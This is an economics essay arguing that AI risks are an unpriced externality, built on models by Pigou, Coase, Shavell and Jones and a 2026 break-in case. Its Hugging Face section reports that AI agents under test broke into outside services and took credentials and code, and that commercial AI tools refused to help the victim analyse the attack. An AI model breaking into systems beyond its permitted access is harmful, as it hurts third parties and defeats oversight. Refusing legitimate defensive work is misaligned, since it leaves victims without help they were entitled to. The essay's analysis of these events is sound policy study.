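# Unpriced Externalities and Misaligned Corporate and Military Incentives as Grounds for AI Regulation

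## What does it mean to say that the risks of AI are an unpriced externality?

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it and who neither pay nor receive anything for it. Smoke from a factory is the usual example. One of the main economic arguments for regulating advanced AI is that its risks are an externality. Frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable in the world, collect the revenue from those models. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, or helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the loss falls on people who never did business with the company. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend less on safety than would be best for society. A related argument is that companies competing for customers, and states competing for military advantage, may take risks that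 the people inside them would rather avoid.

*Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* (2026), an article in the newspaper The National, compared frontier AI to the polluting factories of a century ago while discussing a call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for independent safety evaluators and common standards. The economics behind the comparison predates the computer, and much of the dispute about AI is over which parts of that economics apply.

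### Smoke, lighthouses and Pigou's tax

The private cost of running a coal-burning factory is what the owner pays for coal, wages, machines and rent. The social cost is the private cost plus what the smoke costs everyone else in laundry, repainting and illness. Because the owner doesn't pay for the effects of the smoke, they play no part in his decisions. Economists call this failing to internalise the cost.

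The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou built a general theory on this gap in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He argued that investors follow their private return, and that where it differs from the return to society as a whole, self-interest puts money in the wrong places. One of his examples was smoke, which he described as a "heavy uncharged loss on the community". He listed spending on smoke prevention, lighthouses and lamps at the doors of private houses among the investments that bring their investors too little because strangers enjoy so much of the benefit. A developer's safety effort (the money, computing power, staff and delay that it spends to lower the chance or size of harm) fits the same description. Pigou also put scientific research on the list and called it the most important item, so his theory can't be used only against technology companies, whose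 inventions can benefit strangers as well as impose costs on them.

A public good, such as a lighthouse, is something many people can use at once without using it up, and its owner cannot easily exclude those who do not pay. Marta Khomyn, in *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*, a commentary of October 2026, applies the term to AI safety because each company bears only a fraction of the cost of a disaster but keeps the rewards of speed. She adds that without government standards, investments in safety will bring companies negative returns. That is too strong as a general rule, since the first dollars a company spends on safety may well protect the company itself, with returns falling short only as spending rises.

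Pigou wanted the state to change investors' incentives by subsidizing activities that help strangers and taxing those that hurt them. Economists now call a charge equal to the harm an activity imposes on others a Pigouvian tax. If the smoke from a ton of coal does $30 of damage, whoever burns it pays $30 a ton, and fits a filter wherever that costs less than the tax. Pigou did not think taxes would always be enough. Where many people's actions affect one another, as in town planning, he wanted an authority with the power to control building directly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the tax idea to AI. It lists uncharged costs ranging from carbon emissions to cyberattacks and catastrophic risk, and concedes that some are too diffuse to price easily.

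### How much safety a developer buys

Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, put the problem into a form that transfers readily to AI. Someone whose activity may cause an accident spends money on care. More care makes the accident less likely, though each further dollar achieves less than the one before. For an AI developer, let s be its safety effort and p(s) the probability of a disaster given that effort. Let L be the loss that the developer itself would bear, including court damages, lost customers and a fall in its share price. Let H be the whole harm to everyone, the developer included. The two problems are then:

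- The developer chooses s to minimise s + p(s)L.
- Society would choose s to minimise s + p(s)H.

Shavell's central result, which he credits to a 1973 proof by Brown, is that an injurer who has to pay for all the harm will take the socially optimal amount of care out of self-interest. At that optimum, one more dollar of safety effort prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm to everyone (the harm multiplied by its probability). Some risk remains, because removing the last of it would cost more than it saves.

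An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose that p(s) = 0.02·exp(−s/200), with s in millions of dollars. A developer that makes no effort then runs a 2% risk of disaster, and each $139 million of effort halves the risk. Suppose also that H is $500 billion and L is $20 billion.

The developer keeps spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, so (0.02·L/200)·exp(−s/200) = 1. Solving for s gives s = 200·ln(L/10,000), with s and L in millions of dollars. For L = 20,000, the developer spends 200·ln 2, or about $139 million. Replacing L with H gives the best amount for society, which is 200·ln 50, or about $782 million.

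| | Developer's choice | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Safety effort | $139 million | $782 million |
| Risk of disaster | 1% | 0.04% |
| Developer's expected cost (effort plus its own expected loss) | $339 million | $790 million |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $4.8 billion | $192 million |
| Total expected cost | $5.1 billion | $1.0 billion |

The developer's first $139 million cuts the risk from 2% to 1% and saves it $200 million in expected losses. A second $139 million would cut the risk to 0.5% but save the developer only $100 million, so it stops at 1%. That further cut would save society $2.5 billion in expected losses. At the developer's stopping point, one more dollar spent on reducing the risk would prevent $25 of expected harm, $24 of which would have fallen on other people.

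In this example, the gap between the two levels of effort equals 200·ln(H/L), so it depends on the developer's share of the harm, not its total size. If the developer's loss L equals the total harm H, there is no gap, however large the catastrophe. People who hold that markets already reward safety are in effect claiming that L is close to H. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, which is one reason to expect L to fall far short of H in the largest disasters. On these figures, a developer with less than $10 billion at stake would spend nothing on safety.

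A Pigouvian tax would close the gap by charging the developer p(s)(H − L), the expected loss to outsiders. The tax would be $4.8 billion if the developer spent $139 million on safety, and $192 million if it spent $782 million. The developer would then raise its safety effort to the social optimum out of self-interest. To set the tax, however, the tax collector has to know both p(s) and H.

H also has to include deaths, which economists convert into money using the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people are willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the standard illustration. If 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one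 expected death. The US Department of Transportation puts the figure at $14.2 million for 2025 under its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). At that rate, the invented H of $500 billion would cover about 35,000 deaths and no other damage. Because the method relies on what people pay to avoid small risks, it is much less reliable for an event that could kill a large part of humanity.

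Developers choose how many AI systems to build and how widely to release them, as well as how much effort to put into safety. Shavell draws the same distinction between how often a person engages in an activity and how much care they take each time. A driver who bears none of the harm from accidents will drive too much as well as too fast. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that decides both how much AI to deploy and how well to defend it against breaches. The risk of its own losses can lead the firm to limit deployment, but when outsiders bear part of the loss, it deploys at least as much AI as is socially optimal, and may well deploy more.

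### Why the victims cannot buy their own safety

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) argued that an uncharged harm does not by itself justify a tax. He pointed out that stopping a factory's smoke harms the factory and its customers, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, and the people involved may be able to settle that among themselves. In his example, a cattle-raiser's steers stray onto a neighbour's farm, where two destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of that steer, and he forgoes this money if he keeps it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3 above his other costs. If bargaining costs nothing, the herd therefore ends up the same size under both laws, without a tax.

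The same reasoning applies to the invented figures for AI. Raising safety effort from $139 million to $782 million would leave the developer about $450 million worse off and outsiders about $4.6 billion better off. Any payment to the developer between those two sums would leave both sides better off, so the outsiders should buy the extra safety.

They cannot, and Coase gave the first reason. The parties to a bargain have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it, and these steps often cost so much that no deal is made. If $4.6 billion were divided evenly among eight billion people, each would get about 58 cents, which is hardly enough to compensate them for the time it takes to read the contract.

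If everyone nevertheless agreed to put in ten cents, everyone would come out ahead. But a person who keeps the ten cents is just as safe as one who pays, and one missing contribution makes no difference to the outcome, so each person does better by keeping the money. The outcome in which nobody pays is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. Such an equilibrium can be bad for every player. Rival developers can face the same problem, since each may wish that all of them would slow down.

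*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a strongly pro-market economist, describes how bargaining fails as harm spreads to more people. A noisy bakery can compensate a few neighbours, perhaps with free bread. Dirty air across a whole city has too many victims for that, but the city's government can act on their behalf. No government has authority over the whole planet, and politicians have little reason to work now on preventing damage that is decades away. With AI, people also disagree about whether the danger is real. A reader's comment under the essay adds that Coase's kind of bargaining requires enforced property rights, and the worst AI disasters could bring down the governments that enforce them. Future generations, who might lose the most, cannot negotiate or pay.

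Coase would not have concluded from any of this that regulation must follow. He accepted that it could improve matters where a harm affects many people, as smoke does. He also warned that public administration is expensive, fallible and subject to political pressure, and that general rules get applied to cases they do not fit. He thought that regulating a harm would sometimes cost more than leaving it alone.

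### Misaligned companies and misaligned machines

Writers on AI use the word "misaligned" for two different problems. Misaligned incentives are rewards that lead an organisation to act against society's interest or its own stated aims. AI misalignment is a fault in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Either can occur without the other. A company may sell an obedient model to fraudsters because the sales are profitable. A developer that cared about every dollar of H could still train a misaligned model, since nobody yet knows how to specify exactly what a model should do.

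The problems can also compound each other. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes an economy in which AI agents divert some of their effort. More AI capacity increases both the diversion and the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Each investor treats that risk as fixed because one investor's capacity barely changes it. A planner who adds up all the investors' effects finds that extra capacity is worth less to society than to the people who install it.

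The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It treats the gap between training objectives and developers' real goals as a shortfall in scientific understanding, and discusses company incentives separately, under market failures. The section on market failures is the nearest thing to a current official statement of the externality argument. It says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when people use an AI system to create sexual images of someone without consent, the victim bears a cost that is not part of the cost of developing the product. The report says that market dynamics "may" create a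 mismatch between company incentives and the socially optimal level of risk reduction, but it does not try to measure that mismatch. It also notes that computer scientists cannot yet give reliable, quantified assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. The value of p(s) for any real model is therefore a matter of judgement.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for regulation runs as follows.

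1. Much of the harm that advanced AI could do would fall on people other than the developer.
2. The law does not make the developer pay for all of that harm, so L is smaller than H.
3. Rivalry between companies and between states widens the gap, because a developer that slows down alone loses ground to the others.
4. Voluntary effort, whether it comes from conscience, concern for reputation or agreements within the industry, does not close the gap.
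5. Governments can close at least part of it through regulation, at a cost smaller than the harm they prevent.

The argument does not depend on rivalry, because a developer with no competitors would still weigh L where society would weigh H. The second premise is essential, since a developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would be careful without a regulator. The fifth premise answers Coase's point that government intervention can be worse than even a serious market failure.

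Official support is stronger for some of the premises than for others. Bengio and colleagues are clearest about harm to third parties. They say it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with AI, and that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals. They find limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work over time. They make no recommendation on whether governments should regulate.

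## Which harms from AI do developers pay for, and which fall on others?

How much of the harm a developer bears depends mostly on who is hurt. A customer can stop paying if a model performs badly, but people who aren't customers have no payments to withhold.

| Who is hurt | Example | What charges the developer | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | A travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking | Lower fees, lost contracts | Fairly strongly for common, visible faults |
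| Identifiable third parties | AI agents break into another company's systems | Lawsuits, bad publicity, the cost of the clean-up | Unevenly, since someone has to trace the harm |
| The public at large | Misinformation spreads through a whole country | General reputation, fear of new laws | Weakly |
| Future people | A disaster decades from now | Long-term share value, the conscience of owners and staff | Hardly at all |

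### Customers can pay for safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The AI lowers the businesses' running costs, but it sometimes makes mistakes that damage their reputation or bring fines. The provider bears none of these losses. It still has a reason to make the model safer, because a travel agency will pay more for a chatbot that makes fewer such mistakes.

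The provider first decides how much safety training to do, measured by the amount of data n it uses. It then bargains with each business over the fee. Each business can add safety training of its own, k, before they all compete for customers. The cost of each unit a business sells is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when there is little safety training. The exponent β sets how quickly training reduces accidents, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how well the provider's general training carries over to one business. Each business trains until the total safety level, k + n^ρ, reaches (βbA/r)^(1/(1+β)), unless the provider's training has already taken it past that level. In this formula, r is the price of a unit of training data, and A is the profit the business loses when its unit cost rises by a dollar.

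Competition works through A. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, but the industry gains much less. Businesses therefore generally do more safety training than would maximise their combined profits. With five businesses selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the formulas give a safety level about 53% above the one that maximises industry profit. This is still about 3% below the best level for the businesses and their consumers together, though with more similar products the safety level would exceed that too.

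More competition can also reduce safety, because each business has smaller sales and profits and so gains less from lowering its costs. In the same example, going from two businesses to five lowers the safety level by about 17%. The effect reverses if the provider does all the training, because one round of training then benefits every customer.

The provider may do too little training because its fees capture only part of the value of a safer model. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the businesses still do some training themselves, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The businesses make up the shortfall, each paying separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them.

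Tsoy also finds that shifting part of the liability from the businesses to the provider changes only the fee, which rises to match. Similarly, Coase's cattle-raiser and farmer reach the same result whether or not the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, because they can bargain.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. The main model counts harm to consumers only if it damages the business's reputation or leads to a fine. In an appendix, Tsoy adds the rest of that harm and finds two opposing effects: safer models cause fewer accidents per use, but they also get used more.

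### Outsiders have nothing to withhold

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* covers losses that fall on people with no contract. The firm in this model uses AI and doesn't build it, but a developer that runs its own AI agents faces the same choice. With α for deployment and d for spending on defence, the firm maximises

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]·λαθ − d

The first two terms are the productivity gain, which grows with the AI's capability θ and the firm's readiness to use it, μ, and eventually levels off. The third term is the expected loss from security breaches, where α/(α + d) is the probability of a breach and λαθ is the damage. When λθ is greater than 1, the firm's best choice is α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

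If each dollar the firm loses in a breach comes with e dollars of loss to outsiders, replacing λ with (1 + e)λ gives the best level for society. For a financial firm, the paper uses θ = μ = 2, λ = 1.25 and e = 1. The firm would deploy 4 units of AI if breaches were impossible, and deploys 1.84 when it counts only its own losses. Counting outsiders' losses too would reduce this to 0.53. The firm also spends 0.58 on defending each unit, while the best amount for society is 1.24. If a regulator could limit deployment but not control defence, the best limit would be even lower, at 0.26, because every unit would be poorly defended.

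These are illustrations, not estimates. The paper scales λ from industry figures on the cost of data breaches and simply assumes e. The scale is crude enough that, with the paper's healthcare numbers, the best amount of AI for society comes out at zero. The direction of the error is more reliable than its size, because the firm ignores a loss that a customer would have made it pay for.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

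In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models but was still checking whether customer data was affected. The agents also downloaded private source code, according to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone). By the end of July, OpenAI had found breaches of four other services (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names Modal Labs as another company the agents hacked.

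Hugging Face had to investigate and contain the attack itself. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attackers' code because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. The company instead used an open Chinese model to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Safeguards that other developers had built to protect the public hindered a victim's defence, so safety efforts can also harm outsiders.

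Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, chose not to sue OpenAI. He asked it to give researchers and developers $100 million of computing power to build better defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed at the time of Jacobs's report. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in.

Delay was the largest reported harm to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to August 28, six weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. The release of Astra, OpenAI's next model, also slipped by some weeks. In Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026), a spokesperson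 explained that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time over safety.

There were smaller costs too. By early August, the investigation had used 3 million hours of processor time. Experts told Forlini this was worth between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken the time from its existing research budget. OpenAI's expanded monitoring of AI agents is a continuing expense, using about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no dollar total.

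The break-in caused only part of the delay. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might be capable of serious cyberattacks without human guidance, and its own safety policy then required a pause. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The two-week pause is the easiest part of the delay to attribute to the break-in, because OpenAI itself links the two.

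OpenAI's lost training time did not compensate the victims, but a developer's incentive to prevent harm depends mostly on how much it expects to lose. This is why a Pigouvian tax doesn't have to go to the victims. OpenAI may have lost more than the outsiders did in this case, so the incident is weak evidence that developers don't bear the losses they cause.

The case is also unusual because the victim was a well-known technology company that could detect the intrusion and had a large audience when it disclosed it, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares on the stock market and needed investors to trust it. If agents had broken into a small clinic that never found out who was responsible, OpenAI might have paid nothing.

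Even here, the prospect of such losses did not prevent the break-in. Metz and Stone reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have responded faster to some early signals. Perhaps the company had too little at stake to act on them, or perhaps nobody understood them. A larger penalty would help more with the first problem than the second.

### The public and people not yet born

When a harm is spread thinly over millions of people, few of them lose enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The developer still has its reputation to protect, but people often cannot tell whose model caused the damage. They may then blame the whole industry, so a careless company bears only part of the reputational harm it causes.

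Future people have even less influence. Share prices reflect expected future profits, so a company has some reason to avoid harms that it will have to pay for later. But at a discount rate of 7% a year, a $1 billion loss 30 years from now counts as only about $131 million today, and as nothing if the company expects never to pay it. If a catastrophe prevented people from being born, they would never be able to demand compensation.

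### Would developers risk their own lives?

Extinction would kill AI developers too, so they would bear part of the harm themselves. Some critics of the externality argument conclude that developers already have every reason to avoid it. Developers do have a reason, but each one's own life is a tiny fraction of the lives that would be lost.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, somewhat below the US Department of Transportation's figure, the risk costs each person $100,000. A founder who stands to gain $1 billion may accept the risk for himself, since the gain is 10,000 times the cost. The 340 million people in the United States would together need $34 trillion in compensation to accept the same risk, and that excludes the rest of the world.

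The $10 million figure comes from much smaller risks, and a rich founder may value his life far more highly. If he values it at $1 billion, the 1% risk costs him $10 million, a hundredth of what he stands to gain. The risk would outweigh his gain only if he valued his life at more than $100 billion. If he also counted the risk to 10,000 employees, at $100,000 each, that would add $1 billion to the cost. This would cancel out his gain, but it is only 1/34,000 of the cost to Americans as a whole.

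Sharing the danger restrains people when the danger is great enough. Hardly anyone would take a 50% chance of death for money. But a founder could reasonably accept a wide range of smaller risks for himself that would be a terrible deal for everyone else, unless AI benefited the public enough to make up for them.

### What if developers think the risk is small?

The objection is harder to answer if developers believe the risk is tiny. If the true chance of extinction were one in a million, the risk would cost the founder $10 and all Americans together $3.4 billion. AI's benefits to the public could easily be worth more than that. A founder who believed this could care about everyone's life as much as his own and still go ahead.

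Some industry leaders do believe the risk is tiny. In November 2026, Delangue put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). He said this less than four months after AI agents had broken into his company. Others in the industry are more worried, so this belief can't explain everyone's behaviour. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of the need to slow down.

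Underestimating the risk reduces a developer's safety effort in the same way as bearing only part of the loss. In the earlier invented example, total harm H was $500 billion, and the best level of safety effort was $782 million. Let q be the developer's estimate of the risk as a fraction of the true risk, and let L again be its own loss. Its safety effort is then 200·ln(50·q·L/H), in millions of dollars, or zero if that is negative. A developer that would pay for all the harm but believes the risk is a tenth of its true size spends about $322 million. A developer that bears only $20 billion of the loss spends about $139 million if it judges the risk correctly, and nothing if it believes the risk is a tenth of its true size.

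An outsider who sees only the spending cannot tell which problem is to blame, but the problems need different remedies. The threat of damages after a disaster has little effect on a developer who thinks the disaster won't happen. A tax collected in advance would influence him because he must pay it whatever he believes, but it would help only if the government estimated the risk better than he does. Independent testing and research could improve both estimates.

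Developers themselves have too little reason to pay for research into how likely a disaster is. A developer that would bear a twenty-fifth of the harm gains much less from that research than society does. The externality may therefore cause some of developers' ignorance about the risk.

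## How much should society spend on AI safety, and do AI's unpriced benefits change the answer?

The earlier example of a developer that spent $139 million on safety, when $782 million would have been best for society, was invented. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses real figures where they exist to estimate how much the United States should spend to lower the risk that AI kills everyone. In most of the cases Jones considers, the answer is at least 1% of GDP a year, even when he gives no weight to future generations. He has strong support for the value he places on lives, but much weaker support for how much safety the money would buy.

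### From Covid-19 to 5% of GDP

Jones starts by comparing AI with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If giving up 4% of GDP was a sensible response to Covid-19, a similar sum might be sensible for AI.

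Jones gives the comparison only limited weight. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. People also had good reason to think staying at home would reduce infections, and there is no equally obvious measure against a dangerous AI.

He then values a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is again worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the risk falls within the next two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years, at about 5% of GDP a year.

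The $100,000 is the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk, so a programme that removes a tenth of it is worth only $10,000 to that person. Jones calls his calculation selfish because it ignores future generations.

### The full model

In Jones's model, people give up a share s of GDP each year for T years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or does not. The probability of extinction is

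δ(s) = δ₀[1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. ξ is the share of the removable part that one year's GDP would remove, and sT is total spending measured in years of GDP. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending one year's GDP would then cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending could bring it below 0.5%.

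With these inputs, the model's best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The last column below shows how changing one input at a time affects this figure.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations | Best spending if this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% | 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% | 5.9% if the share is 20% |
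| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% | 7.2% if the share is 20% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million | 8.3% if the value is $5 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 | 10.2% if it arrives in 20 years |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he gave some weight to one future generation the size of today's population, the average rose to 18.4%. When he ignored future people but allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average was 20.7%.

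In most of the runs where the best amount to spend is zero, the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, cutting either φ or ξ to a fifth of its value, or cutting the risk to 0.1%, is enough to bring the best amount to zero.

### How much risk a dollar removes

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would reduce each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, a benefit worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. In the March 2025 version of the paper, this spending is still optimal because the equation includes the risk reduction from all ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Including all ten years of lost consumption reduces optimal spending to zero in the baseline and in most of the simulated cases.

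Even the first dollars spent on AI safety return less than they cost. In the baseline, spending the first 1% of US GDP, about $310 billion, lowers the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points. Across 340 million Americans, that reduction is worth $118 billion, or 38 cents for each dollar spent.

AI safety may still be a good buy, because the answer depends on ξ, which nobody has measured. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 3.4 million. In Jones's baseline, $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 9 million, and the hundredth billion does almost as much good as the first. The first money spent can probably lower the risk by more than that, since it can go to the most promising work.

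Jones also offers a rougher calculation without ξ. He supposes that raising safety spending by 1% would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its size. He multiplies this ratio, 0.01, by a 1% risk and by 180, the value of an average American's remaining life in years of consumption. The result is 1.8% of GDP. If that is the total for ten years, it comes to 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion. This seems more defensible than 8% or 16% of GDP, although the ratio it starts from is also a guess. In slides from August 2025, Jones settled on a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, as an amount straightforward to justify.

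More money could also do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold), a forum post about Jones's paper, asked how much risk each dollar was supposed to remove. The commenter pointed out that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and that $100 billion a year might do net damage. Jones's formula excludes this possibility because it assumes that spending never raises the risk.

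### Current spending

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers from mid-2026, gives the best recent estimate of charitable spending. Its figures add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some grants appear twice because one funder gives to another.

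The total leaves out spending by governments and developers. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's funding and research, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. No comparable total exists for developers' spending, and one would be hard to define because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product.

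The $1.8 billion is about 0.006% of US GDP. If governments and developers each spent five times as much as the philanthropists, the total would be about $20 billion, still well short of $56 billion. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That is plausible for anyone who puts the risk near 1% and thinks research, testing and monitoring can reduce it, but someone who puts the risk at one in a million has no such reason to spend more.

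### The benefits that developers cannot charge for

The calculation so far counts only what AI might destroy. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the developers of new technology have captured about 2.2% of its value in American business outside farming since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their share starts at about 7% and then shrinks. Nearly all the rest goes to customers, mostly through lower prices and better products.

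If AI follows this pattern, other people gain about $44 for every dollar that developers gain. A developer that considers only its own profit will then turn down some projects that would benefit society, as Pigou worried would happen with scientific research. The firm in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* deploys too much AI, but it might well deploy too little if outsiders also gained $44 for every dollar it gained.

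The 2.2% is an average across very different inventions over half a century, and AI developers may keep more or less than that. A company can charge more for a model with no close rival, but very little for one that competes with free models. Even so, a large unpriced benefit is at least as well documented as a large unpriced cost.

### How much AI to build, and how carefully

AI's unpriced benefits mainly affect how much AI to build, which is a separate choice from how carefully to build it. Suppose the developer in the earlier example expects to make $400 million from a model before paying for safety or any disaster. If that is 2.2% of the model's total value to society, the model is worth about $18 billion. If the developer spends the $139 million it prefers on safety, expected costs to society are $5.1 billion and the net gain is about $13 billion. If it spends $782 million, expected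 costs fall to $1.0 billion and the net gain rises to about $17 billion.

The model is worth building in both cases, but the extra safety effort adds $4 billion. It would add the same amount if the model were worth $180 billion. The benefits don't change how much safety effort is best, because people receive them whether or not the developer is careful.

AI's unpriced benefits justify spending more on safety if a disaster would wipe them out, because society then has more to lose. Suppose the disaster would do $500 billion of damage and also destroy $500 billion of future benefits. Counting the lost benefits raises the best amount to spend on safety from $782 million to about $921 million (200·ln 100).

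Even so, a safety requirement can deprive the public of a model's benefits. At the higher level of effort, the developer's own expected cost is $790 million, but it makes only $400 million from the model. It would drop the project, and the public would lose a model that was worth $13 billion even when built carelessly. The public would do better to pay for part of the safety work than to lose the model. This problem is worst for products with small profits and large public benefits, such as tools for treating diseases of the poor. A company that earns billions from a model can afford the extra $643 million.

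### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Jones treats AI's danger as fixed and asks when AI is worth having at all. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and looks for the highest risk that society should accept.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling. Even infinite wealth would then make today's Americans only modestly better off, so they would be foolish to risk their lives for it.

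| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column is so much higher because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. If AI cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, life expectancy in the model would rise from 100 to 200 years. Jones treats a death from cancer and a death from AI as equally bad, so a large cut in ordinary deaths can outweigh a large risk of extinction. He acknowledges that many people think it is worse for everyone to die at once than for the same number to die separately.

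In a simpler version of the model, a small change in the risk of extinction can reverse the decision. Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for a year at a 1% risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that growth adds. At a 2% risk the loss is 12%, so the AI should never run. At 1%, society should keep running it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

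A cutoff of 29% means that an AI with a 25% chance of killing everyone is better than never having AI. These figures shouldn't be read as safety targets, because a 25% risk isn't acceptable if another year of work would reduce it to 5%. Jones says at the end of the paper that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further, and only then compare it with the benefits.

### When safety takes time

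Safety work conflicts most directly with AI's benefits when it delays AI. Spending on safeguards, tests and monitoring need not hold up a cure for cancer, but delaying AI by a year might. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it reduces expected harm by more than the value of the benefits people lose in that year.

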